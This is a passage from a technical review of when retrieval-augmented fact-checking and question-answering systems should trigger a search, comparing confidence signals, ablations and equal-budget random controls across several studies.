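The results for fine-tuned LLaVA on MR² show that error detection can achieve little without useful evidence. The calculation suggests that ExDR retrieved for about a quarter of the posts. The model had misclassified 68.7% of these, compared with 36.1% of all posts, so the trigger found nearly half of all errors. But retrieving one example raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 64.7%. With two examples, triggered retrieval raised it to 64.0%, while retrieving for every post raised it to 68.6%. Retrieving two examples for a random quarter of the posts would have gained about 1.1 points, so the low-confidence posts were worse candidates for two-example retrieval than random ones.

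### Which signals matter

Ding and colleagues removed one signal at a time and averaged the results over the three smaller untuned models:

| Trigger | RI on AMG | RE on AMG | RI on MR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 49.0 | 1.70 | 46.1 |
| Without label-level score | 45.9 | 1.46 | 44.7 |
| Without token support | 43.3 | 1.36 | 43.4 |
| Without sentence-level confidence | 47.9 | 1.61 | 45.7 |

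Removing token support reduced RI the most on both datasets, which is surprising because this signal only counts candidate words and ignores their probabilities. On MR², however, removing it raised RE slightly, from 1.75 to 1.82.

Removing sentence-level confidence had the smallest effect, lowering RI by 1.1 points on AMG and 0.4 on MR². This agrees with the earlier evidence that the probability of an explanation's words adds little once the model has chosen its label.

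The ablation has two weaknesses. First, these models have an average base error rate of 39.0% on AMG, so the full trigger beats chance by 10 points, but most of that lead comes from LLaVA. Second, dropping a signal also removes a condition for retrieval, so the trigger fires more often unless the remaining thresholds become stricter. Its RI can then fall toward the base error rate even if the dropped signal was no better than the others.

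The explanation may be more useful for choosing evidence than for deciding when to search. In a separate ablation with full retrieval, the researchers removed the guess about the type of deception, which comes from the explanation, and average accuracy on AMG fell from 74.9% to 71.0%. When they also removed the names of people, places and organizations from the search, accuracy fell to 66.5%.

After fine-tuning, token support contributed very little to the trigger. Ding and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes token probabilities more uniform from post to post. This would hurt token support in particular, because it counts ten candidate words, and a model trained to write "real" or "fake" gives almost no probability to most of them.

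Fine-tuning has mixed effects on confidence in other tasks too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of settings for text-generation models. Fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 of them and better in 104. Confidence often changed without a matching change in output quality, partly because it reflected how close an input was to the training data.

### Requiring one, two or three low signals

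The researchers also compared ExDR's rule, which needs all three signals to be low, with rules that need only one or two. Each cell gives the share of AMG posts triggered, then accuracy with two retrieved examples:

| Low signals required | Qwen 7B | InternVL 8B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 32B | InternVL 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.4 / 69.0 | 99.7 / 71.2 | 33.4 / 68.2 | 40.7 / 72.3 | 39.0 / 68.2 |
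| Two | 30.9 / 67.0 | 97.7 / 71.0 | 35.4 / 68.1 | 73.1 / 72.4 | 21.0 / 67.3 |
| Three | 67.4 / 70.6 | 59.2 / 68.8 | 27.2 / 75.9 | 54.6 / 70.8 | 10.8 / 67.7 |

Requiring more conditions lowers the trigger rate at each step only for the two InternVL models, although Ding and colleagues write that it does so consistently. For Qwen 32B, the rate rises from 40.7% to 73.1% and then drops to 54.6%. The rate can rise because each rule has its own tuned thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of signals required.

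Requiring all three signals before retrieving evidence gave the best accuracy only for Qwen 7B and LLaVA. Averaged over the four models other than LLaVA, accuracy was 70.2% when one signal was required and 69.5% when all three were, though requiring all three led to less retrieval on average.

### Accuracy with and without the trigger

To see what ExDR's choice of posts adds, its accuracy can be set against the expected accuracy of retrieving for the same number of random posts. These are the results for untuned models on AMG with one retrieved example, in percent:

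| Model | No retrieval | Random posts (calculated) | ExDR trigger | Full retrieval | F1, trigger | F1, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 63.5 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| InternVL 8B | 60.4 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA 7B | 59.1 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 69.0 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| InternVL 26B | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

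The trigger improved accuracy for every model, but retrieving evidence for randomly selected items usually produced most of the same improvement. The trigger beat random selection by 5.2 points for LLaVA, 1.3 to 1.4 for Qwen 7B and InternVL 8B, and almost nothing for InternVL 26B. For Qwen 32B, it did slightly worse than random selection.

Retrieving evidence for every post was more accurate than using the trigger for all five untuned models, and the same was true with two examples. On these models, ExDR reduces the number of retrievals but loses some accuracy. The threshold search could have produced thresholds high enough to retrieve for every post, but few of 100 random combinations would come close to that, which may be why the selected thresholds were less accurate.

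The results differed on MR². With one example, the trigger was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than full retrieval for four of the five untuned models. The stored AMG posts were less useful there, so skipping some retrievals did less harm to accuracy.

F1 reveals a problem with full retrieval for LLaVA. The published F1 scores only make sense as scores for the Fake class. For most untuned models they are too far above accuracy to be averages over both classes, and for fine-tuned models they are too low to be scores for Real. If 40% of the test posts are fake, as in the whole dataset, accuracy and F1 together determine how many posts of each kind the model got wrong:

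| Untuned LLaVA | Fake posts caught | Real posts called Fake |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 96% | 66% |
| ExDR trigger | 93% | 49% |
| Full retrieval | 43% | 9% |

Without retrieval, LLaVA called most posts fake. Retrieving an example for every post made it overcorrect and miss more than half of the fakes, but its accuracy rose because real posts are more common. The trigger reduced false alarms while keeping nearly all the correct detections. Accuracy alone doesn't show this advantage, which matters for a fake-news detector.

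A much simpler trigger would be to retrieve whenever the model answers "Fake". All five untuned models labelled too many posts fake, so their "Fake" labels were wrong much more often than their "Real" ones. By the same calculation, this trigger would give an RI of about 48% for Qwen 7B, 50% for InternVL 8B, 51% for LLaVA, 43% for Qwen 32B and 44% for InternVL 26B, which beats ExDR for every model except LLaVA without using any confidence signal. For Qwen 7B, it would trigger on 72% of the posts and find about 95% of the errors, while ExDR triggered on 67% and found 72%. ExDR uses the same thresholds for both labels, so it can't exploit the difference in their error rates.

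LLaVA's results with two examples are harder to trust. Ding and colleagues highlight an accuracy of 83.7% with full retrieval but report an F1 of 67.7% for the same run. At that accuracy, about 159 of the 973 labels are wrong. Even if all 159 were missed fakes, F1 for the Fake class would be about 74%, so the two figures can't both describe the same set of labels.

The 75.9% accuracy with the trigger is also suspiciously high. Retrieval was triggered on about 265 posts for LLaVA, which had mislabeled about 170 of them, and the accuracy gain equals a net 163 more correct labels. Retrieval would have had to correct nearly all of those errors and spoil almost none of the 95 correct labels. For the other untuned models, the net gain was between 11% and 32% of the triggered errors. The single-example results, where LLaVA's gain is about half of its triggered errors, are a safer basis for judging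 the method.

After fine-tuning, retrieval improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the five models on AMG, accuracy was 85.2% without retrieval, 86.1% with the trigger and 86.2% with full retrieval, using two examples. Ding and colleagues compare the 86.1% with 83.2% for MGCA, Guo and colleagues' detector. About two points of that 2.9-point difference come from the fine-tuned models, and less than one from ExDR. The trigger gets nearly all of full retrieval's benefit with far fewer retrievals, but that benefit is only one point, or about ten more posts classified correctly.

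### Newer models without retrieval

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do better on AMG without retrieving evidence. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (Qian, Xu et al., 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with LoRA and reached 89.5% with 8 billion parameters and 89.4% with 2 billion. Both scores are above the 86.9% that ExDR reached with its best model, the much larger Qwen 32B, but the comparison is approximate because the 2026 paper filtered the dataset and tested on 883 posts instead of 973.

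A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for a trigger to detect. Qian and colleagues also tested whether the 8-billion-parameter model can detect contradictions between image and text. They wrote accurate descriptions of 100 news photographs, then changed one detail at a time, such as an object or an event, to make 400 false versions. The model labeled only 74 of the false descriptions as fake and accepted all 100 accurate ones, although it had 91.7% accuracy on ordinary posts from the same Twitter dataset, Pheme. If it is equally confident about both kinds of description, a confidence trigger will not start a search to check the false ones.

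## Retrieval-trigger trials in text fact-checking

Text fact-checkers search for passages that may state the missing fact, whereas ExDR looks up similar posts. Three groups have tested rules for when a text fact-checker should search. PCC uses label certainty and reasoning consistency, and SEAC combines uncertainty with a record of what earlier searches achieved. The third group compared several ways of deciding whether to search again and traced each error to its source.

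### PCC's calibration before any search

Wang and colleagues used three datasets of claims to be labeled True or False. SciFact contains scientific claims that experts wrote from biomedical abstracts. FELMWK contains model-generated claims that require world knowledge to check. Each HoVER claim combines several facts from Wikipedia, and the researchers chose the hardest, which combine four. To limit costs, they sampled 187 claims from SciFact and 190 from HoVER.

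PCC's combined score was better calibrated than verbalized confidence in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. With Gemini-2.5-Pro on SciFact, ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.129. With GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, it fell from 0.394 to 0.208. The paper's appendix also lists the ECE of each signal alone. Averaged over the five models, the figures are:

| Dataset | Verbalized confidence | Internal certainty | Reasoning consistency | PCC |
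|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.201 |
| FELMWK | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| HoVER | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.254 | 0.274 |

Most of the improvement comes from reasoning consistency. In the appendix table, consistency alone has the lowest ECE in nine of the 15 settings, PCC in five and certainty in one, which contradicts the statement in the appendix text that PCC had the lowest ECE in nearly all settings. The gaps between PCC and consistency are also small for samples of this size. With 187 claims, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over the paper's 15 bins would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance.

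Consistency's low ECE may be partly due to its lower values. These models' verbalized confidence was too high, so a signal with lower values looks better calibrated even if, like the constant signal described earlier, it doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones.

The AUROC comparison matters more for a trigger. Wang and colleagues report that PCC ranked right labels above wrong ones better than verbalized confidence did, except with GPT-4o on SciFact, and that the gap was largest on HoVER. This is direct evidence that the combined score carries information about errors. But verbalized confidence is a weak baseline, since it often did little better than chance in the earlier measurements.

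### FIRE lets the model decide

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes the main system that PCC is compared with in its trial. FIRE gives the model the claim and any evidence found so far. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise, it writes a search query, and FIRE adds the results to the evidence and prompts the model again. After a set number of searches, the model has to give a verdict. Wang and colleagues call this a trigger based on verbalized confidence, although the model never states its confidence as a number and there is no threshold to tune.

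Forcing FIRE to search more often didn't help. On 631 claims from Factcheck-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.87 on true claims and 0.67 on false ones, at a search cost of $0.44. Requiring at least one search per claim raised the cost to $0.83, and the F1 scores were 0.86 and 0.67. Requiring at least two lowered them to 0.84 and 0.64.

GPT-4o-mini searched much less when it wrote out its reasoning. On 559 claims from three other datasets, its searches cost $0.20 with reasoning and $0.59 when the prompt told it to omit the reasoning. At about a tenth of a cent per search, that is roughly one search for every three claims with reasoning and one per claim without it. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning raises confidence. Omitting the reasoning lowered F1 on false claims from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck, a set of claims from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but raised it from 0.53 to 0.57 on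 FELMWK.

### PCC against FIRE

The following table gives F1 for FIRE, then for PCC:

| Model | SciFact, True | SciFact, False | FELMWK, True | FELMWK, False | HoVER, True | HoVER, False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.39 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
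| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.48 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.61 |

PCC scored higher in 27 of the 30 comparisons. It scored lower on false SciFact claims with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, and on false HoVER claims with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

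With only two labels, accuracy can be calculated from the two F1 scores. By this calculation, GPT-4o's accuracy on HoVER rose from about 56% to 68%, or 22 more correct verdicts on 190 claims. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's gain on SciFact is only six or seven claims.

The largest gain came with a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on FELMWK, where F1 on false claims rose from 0.23 under FIRE to 0.66 under PCC. If Wang and colleagues used the same 184 FELMWK claims as Xie and colleagues, FIRE's scores imply that it labeled only about 18 of the claims False, when 85 were. A model that labels almost every claim True will seldom trigger a search, so FIRE's approach of letting the model decide when to search is least suited to the models that most need retrieved evidence.

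### What else changed between PCC and FIRE

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retrieval trigger, because PCC also writes its queries differently and sends some claims to a deep-search agent, which FIRE doesn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which PCC used FIRE's search module and only the confidence signal differed. PCC again had the higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This test covered SciFact, FELMWK and FacTool-QA, another set of general-knowledge claims, but not HoVER, where GPT-4o's gain had been largest.

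Neither comparison matched the number of searches. Wang and colleagues write that PCC's better calibration makes retrieval more efficient, but they don't report how often either system searched. PCC searches whenever either of its signals is low, so it may have searched far more often than FIRE. A comparison with equal numbers of searches would have shown whether PCC chose better claims to search for or just more of them. FIRE's results with forced searches suggest that extra searches alone don't always help, but the claims in those tests were simpler than HoVER's.

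FELMWK is also a poor test of any trigger, because searching barely changes scores on it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.65 without search and 0.77 and 0.63 with it. PCC's 0.79 and 0.68 are only two and three points above GPT-4o without search. The dataset also limits what a better system can achieve. Xie and colleagues attributed 33 of FIRE's 66 errors on it to items that weren't claims, were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

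Wang and colleagues' FELMWK scores for FIRE and three other rivals with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exactly match those in Xie and colleagues' paper. Wang's group apparently reused the published scores, which would mean that the systems searched the web at different times and may have found different pages.

### Choosing the kind of search

PCC's signals also determine how it searches. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the claims where the two signals disagree and compared a targeted search, which uses a single focused query, with deep search. These are the macro-F1 scores:

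| Certainty | Consistency | Search | SciFact | FELMWK | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Deep | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| High | Low | Targeted | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Low | High | Deep | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Low | High | Targeted | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The paper's text contradicts this table. It states that deep search did better on all three datasets when certainty was low and consistency high, and it attributes the scores of 0.65 on SciFact and 0.52 on HoVER to deep search. The table lists both scores under targeted search. The table also fits PCC's design better, since PCC uses targeted search for these claims. If the table is right, targeted search won five of the six comparisons and lost only on FELMWK.

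The largest gain from targeted search, 12 points, was for claims where the model was certain but contradicted itself. Conflicting explanations give the system something specific to look up. This resembles the ExDR trial, where the explanation was more useful for choosing evidence than for deciding when to retrieve it. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many claims fell into each group, and with fewer than 200 claims per dataset, some groups may be very small.

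### SEAC adds the expected gain from another search

SEAC always searches once. To decide whether to search again, it adds the expected gain to the current risk of error and subtracts a penalty for the extra search. Dong and colleagues set the penalty at 0.10 and the threshold at 0.56, so a risk of 0.5 and an expected gain of 0.2 give 0.60, which is high enough for SEAC to search again. SEAC estimates the expected gain from the 20 most similar past cases in which it searched again. Its memory of past cases starts empty, grows as it works through the claims, and never contains the correct labels.

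It was tested on SciFact, LIAR and FEVER. LIAR contains short political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. FEVER contains claims drawn from Wikipedia, each labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

| | SciFact | LIAR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 | 2,297 | 19,998 |
| SEAC's accuracy | 71.3% | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Best rival's accuracy | 66.7% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
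| Accuracy of FIRE, as adapted | 37.0% | 59.2% | 41.5% |
| SEAC's extra searches per claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

SEAC's lead is statistically significant on LIAR and FEVER. On SciFact it comes to 14 claims and could be chance.

The best competing systems have no mechanism for deciding when to search. Those that do, including FIRE, did much worse, but Dong and colleagues had adapted them to a shared setup that may not suit them. On SciFact, the adapted FIRE scored below both the 41.3% that a system would get by labelling every claim as supported and the 45.3% that a language model got without evidence.

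Dong and colleagues gave these competing systems the same limit on extra searches as SEAC, but a system could stop well short of the limit, so the comparison wasn't budget-matched. On SciFact, the best competing system used 0.28 extra searches per claim and SEAC used 1.00. On FEVER, one competing system searched almost as often as SEAC (0.60 against 0.64) but reached only 41.6%. The number of searches doesn't explain its gap with SEAC, but differences in how the systems wrote their queries might.

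### SEAC's selectivity

SEAC made exactly one extra search for every SciFact claim, though it was allowed up to five. On LIAR, where the limit was one, it also made one extra search for every claim. Always searching once more would have produced the same choices on both datasets, so only FEVER can test whether SEAC picks the right claims. A comparison with a control that searched again for a random 64% of FEVER claims would have shown whether it does, but the researchers didn't run one.

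They did test parts of the rule on SciFact:

| Version of SEAC | Accuracy on SciFact |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 60.7% |
| Past experience alone | 65.0% |
| Both, with past experience shuffled | 68.5% |
| Both | 71.3% |

This result doesn't clearly support the value-of-information argument that a trigger should estimate the gain from a search as well as the risk of error. The full version searched again for every claim, so its advantage can't have come from choosing which claims to search again. The reduced versions may have lost accuracy because they skipped searches. Past cases also help SEAC write its queries, so shuffling them could have made the queries worse without affecting the decisions to search.

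Another set of tests suggests that much of SEAC's accuracy doesn't come from extra searches. Removing the uncertainty component stopped the extra searches, but accuracy was still 71.0%. Removing a memory component cut them to 0.03 per claim and left accuracy at 70.7%. However, switching off the extra searches directly reduced accuracy to 34.0%. Dong and colleagues explain that other steps in the system can change a label without a search, and advise against reading these results as causal evidence.

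They also counted 52 rescues and 18 harms among the 300 SciFact claims, a net gain of 34, which implies that accuracy rose from 54.3% to 65.7%. Elsewhere the paper reports 36.3% with no extra searches allowed and 71.3% for the full system, so it remains unclear how much the searches contributed.

The most encouraging result is that SEAC's measure of gain can identify useful searches without the correct label, at least to some extent. Dong and colleagues sorted 600 extra searches by this measure. Accuracy rose by 14 points in the top fifth and fell by 4 in the bottom fifth. However, SEAC calculates the gain after the search, while a trigger has to predict it beforehand.

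### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

A search can't correct an error if the model already has the evidence and misjudges it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how often this happens. They used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to check 293 claims. Of these, 100 came from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to fool fact-checkers, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web.

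The basic system searches once, gives the model up to eight passages and asks for a verdict. Validation rules then check the verdict and may replace it with "not enough information". The researchers compared this single search with several ways of searching further:

- A gate asks the model whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, searches for what is missing.
- A ledger plans up to three questions in advance and follows up on those still open.
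- A dependency controller uses the answer to one question in the next query.
- A tool agent chooses its own searches.

The gate is the closest to a confidence trigger, although it relies on the model's own judgment and uses no probabilities.

In the first test, the collections were tiny and contained only evidence selected by human annotators. A single search gave the model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence, so further searching could add almost nothing. No method consistently improved accuracy. The dependency controller lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, partly because a malformed reply at any step counted as a failure.

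With the single search, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the complete evidence was already in the prompt. The model itself gave that answer in 15 of these 33 cases, and the validation rules changed its verdict to that answer in the other 18.

The model often required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the model didn't classify this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's responses treated this as giving no information about the event itself.

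Some of the rules' mistakes were cruder. One rule detects reporting verbs and then checks whether the evidence shows who said what. It misclassified "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states" and so treated the phrase as a report of someone's words. This rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On AVeriTeC, validation as a whole lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% from always answering "refuted".

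In five other cases, the model gave the verdict "supported" even though its written reasoning and its assessment of the passages both indicated that the claim was refuted. The rules detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough information".

Larger models don't necessarily avoid these problems. When ten models judged identical passages, each answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite label. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave this answer least often, 17 times, compared with 37 times for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 28 for the 122-billion-parameter one. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages contained all the evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

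### Searching full collections

The second test used the same claims with realistic collections: all of Wikipedia as distributed with FEVER, and thousands of archived web pages for AVeriTeC. These are the accuracies with the small collections, then with the full ones:

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% → 62.0% | 74.2% → 57.0% | 65.0% → 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
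| Gate | 81.0% → 65.0% | 68.8% → 55.9% | 65.0% → 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0% → 63.0% | 69.9% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% → 66.0% | 66.7% → 51.6% | 65.0% → 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no method recovered the loss. The ledger changed which passages the model read for about four in five claims, but it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

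On the two Wikipedia datasets, almost all the lost accuracy was on the 65 claims whose correct label is "not enough information". The single-search system got 49 of these right with the small collections but only 14 with full Wikipedia. On the 128 claims with evidence, it got 101 right in both cases. The small collections had no passage on the subject of most "not enough information" claims, so the model correctly abstained. Wikipedia always had a passage on the subject, and the model then usually labelled the claim supported or refuted. More searching makes this worse if it only adds passages on the same subject.

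On AVeriTeC, the evidence was hard to find. Of the 99 claims that cite web pages, only 39 had all their cited pages in the collection, and the single search returned all of the cited pages for only six.

Small differences in these results are unreliable, because the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical prompts. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed. They reran the comparison with one copy of the model loaded throughout, which removed most of this variation. In this rerun, the gate gained 1.0 points on FEVER, 4.3 on FEVER 2.0 and 1.0 on AVeriTeC. It corrected seven wrong verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. If the gate made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The gate also took more than twice as many model calls as a single search.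 The ledger and the tool agent still showed no clear gain.

In a further test on 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent used 8.8 model calls per claim but reached 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for a single search.

### Where a better trigger could help

Other studies also suggest that finding the evidence is a major problem. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested language models on biomedical claims. Macro-F1 was 0.331 with only the claim, 0.343 with passages retrieved from the medical paper database PubMed, and 0.648 with evidence chosen by annotators. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that replacing retrieved evidence with annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On climate claims from social media, retrieved passages made language models less accurate than they were without evidence.

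These findings are compatible with those of Pavlíček and colleagues, because the main problem shifts from misjudged evidence to missing evidence as the search gets harder. With the small collections, the model had complete evidence for 56 of the 62 errors on claims with evidence. With the full collections, it had complete evidence for only 20 of 90 errors, and evidence was missing from the prompt in 68 of the other 70.

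A trigger can fix missing evidence only if another search would find it. For 37 of the 90 errors, part of the reference evidence wasn't in the collection. On Wikipedia, the collection always contained the reference evidence, but the single search still failed to retrieve complete evidence for 19 claims, and the gate and ledger recovered it for very few of them. The chance that a search would correct a wrong label was therefore low, so even a perfect confidence signal would have gained little without better search methods.

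A better trigger is most likely to fix errors where the model relies on a false fact from training and never searches. Xie and colleagues read 135 of FIRE's errors and attributed 16 to false facts learned in training. Another 30 involved insufficient or inaccurate evidence, including cases with no search at all, and 26 were mistakes in reasoning. PCC's two signals could plausibly catch some of those 16. The second comparison with FIRE, where only the signal changed, is the best evidence that they do, though it lacks search counts.

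In testing PCC, Wang and colleagues also removed SciFact claims without enough evidence for a verdict, the kind of claim on which searching did the most damage for Pavlíček and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' system must always answer True or False. They therefore didn't test whether PCC would search for such a claim, find related passages and wrongly reach a firm verdict.

A confidence signal may be more useful after the search than before it when the error lies in judging the evidence. Across the ten models, Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 cases where the rules overturned a firm verdict that contradicted the model's own confident assessments of every passage. In 19 of these, the assessments supported the correct label. A system that compared the verdict with the assessments and corrected it would have fixed those 19 errors without another search.

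## Question-answering trials with equal-budget controls

None of the trials of ExDR, PCC or SEAC included a control that retrieves equally often but for randomly chosen inputs. The trials that do include such a control use short factual questions with free-text answers, not classification.

The same comparison would work for classification, but the gain may differ in size because classifiers are more often right by chance and ExDR's stored posts can't contain the explicit answer as a passage can. These trials also mostly measure confidence in the answer itself, so they are much better evidence about signals like the label-level score than about signals from explanations.

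The control matters because final accuracy alone is a weak test of a confidence signal. An earlier benchmark, *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025), compared 27 general methods of estimating uncertainty with eight methods designed for deciding when to retrieve. The general methods led to final answers of similar quality with less computation. But how well a method identified the questions the model could answer alone often didn't match the quality of its final answers. On unfamiliar datasets, methods became significantly worse at identifying these questions, while the quality of the final answers barely changed.

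### Zero, one or five passages

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong and colleagues compared a confidence trigger with random selection in seven settings of about 2,000 questions each. The questions come from TriviaQA and two collections of real search queries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The passages come from either a small pool for each question, which usually contains the answer, or an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

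The model first answers from memory. Its confidence score is the logarithm of sentence-level confidence, computed over this short answer instead of an explanation. The model then reads zero, one or five passages, depending on where the score falls relative to set thresholds.

The control has the same cap on the average number of passages per question as the trigger. It can give every question the same number of passages or randomly assign each question one of two numbers. With small pools and a cap of half a passage per question, the best control gives one passage to a random half of the questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.7% with one, so this control gets about 65.9%. The trigger gives one passage to the half with the lowest confidence and gets about 73.4%.

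The researchers chose both policies on four fifths of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged over twenty such splits. These are the trigger's gains over the best control, in percentage points:

| Questions, model | Passages | Accuracy, 0 → 5 passages | Gain, cap of 0.5 | Gain, cap of 2 | Gain, cap of 2, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Pools | 54.1% → 84.1% | 7.5 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
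| Natural Questions, 8B | Pools | 23.7% → 65.9% | 5.4 | 0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B | Pools | 14.7% → 30.8% | 2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 54.1% → 55.5% | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | Wikipedia | 23.7% → 32.3% | 2.9 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 68.2% → 61.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B | Wikipedia | 34.8% → 34.6% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

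With an average budget of half a passage per question, the trigger beat the equal-budget control by a statistically significant margin in all seven settings. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that a confidence score can pick better inputs for retrieval than chance. The gain comes from using confidence to help choose which questions go without a passage.

With a cap of two passages, every question can have at least one, and rationing them no longer improves results. A trigger can then help mainly by skipping retrieval where it would do harm. There was little harm to avoid with the small pools, where five passages spoiled only 2% to 4% of answers, compared with 8% to 16% for five Wikipedia passages. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the trigger skipped retrieval for 61% of the questions and did better than every policy of retrieving a fixed number of passages.

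However, frequent harm from retrieval doesn't guarantee that a trigger will improve accuracy. On Natural Questions with Wikipedia, a perfect policy could have gained 14.3 points for Qwen3-8B, but the trigger gained only 0.6. Retrieval raised this model's accuracy by 8.6 points on average, so skipping it by mistake hurt accuracy.

A stronger control removes some of the trigger's remaining gains. When the control could also give every question two or three passages, it beat the trigger by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools with a cap of two, and by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions pools with a cap of three. A trigger that compares well with a system that always reads five passages may therefore do worse than one that always reads fewer.

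The 3.5-point gain for Qwen3-32B also depends on the scoring method. The main measure accepts any answer that contains the correct string, and this model writes longer answers when it has passages to read. With exact matching, the gain was 0.6 points. Classification avoids this problem because every reply is one of a few fixed labels.

### Why confidence doesn't show how much to read

Dong and colleagues also took the questions where extra passages changed whether the answer was right, and measured how well low confidence separated the corrected answers from the newly wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 for adding the first passage, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for going from one passage to five, where most results were compatible with chance.

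The definitions suggest why. A first passage can rescue only a wrong answer from memory and harm only a right one, so separating rescues from harms means detecting errors in the answer from memory, which is the answer the score describes. When the model goes from one passage to five, the distinction depends on whether its one-passage answer was wrong, but the score still describes the answer from memory.

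A policy with two thresholds, which chose among zero, one and five passages, did no better than a policy with one. This result is a reason to be cautious about PCC, which uses pre-search signals to choose between a single query and a deep search.

### Charging for the first answer

A trigger must skip retrieval often enough to make up for the time its first answers take. Based on the timings given earlier for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a trigger that chooses between zero and one Wikipedia passage saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 107/132, or 81%, of the questions. Against a system that always reads five passages, the break-even point is 53%.

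In the last column of the table, the control gets as much time as the trigger uses. The trigger then loses in all three pool settings and in one Wikipedia setting. In the three pool settings, its gain stays positive with a cap of half a passage, so rationing gives large gains on the pools when the budget is counted in passages, but not when it is counted in time. In the settings where the trigger still wins, it skips retrieval for 60% to 86% of the questions.

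For a classifier, this delay could be much shorter or much longer. Qwen3-8B took about 27 milliseconds to generate each token. A label-level score may need only one token. ExDR also needs an explanation, and a 40-token explanation would add about a second at this speed. Unless the system needs the explanation anyway, an explanation-level signal would have to be considerably better at choosing which inputs need evidence to justify that delay.

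### How much labelled data the thresholds need

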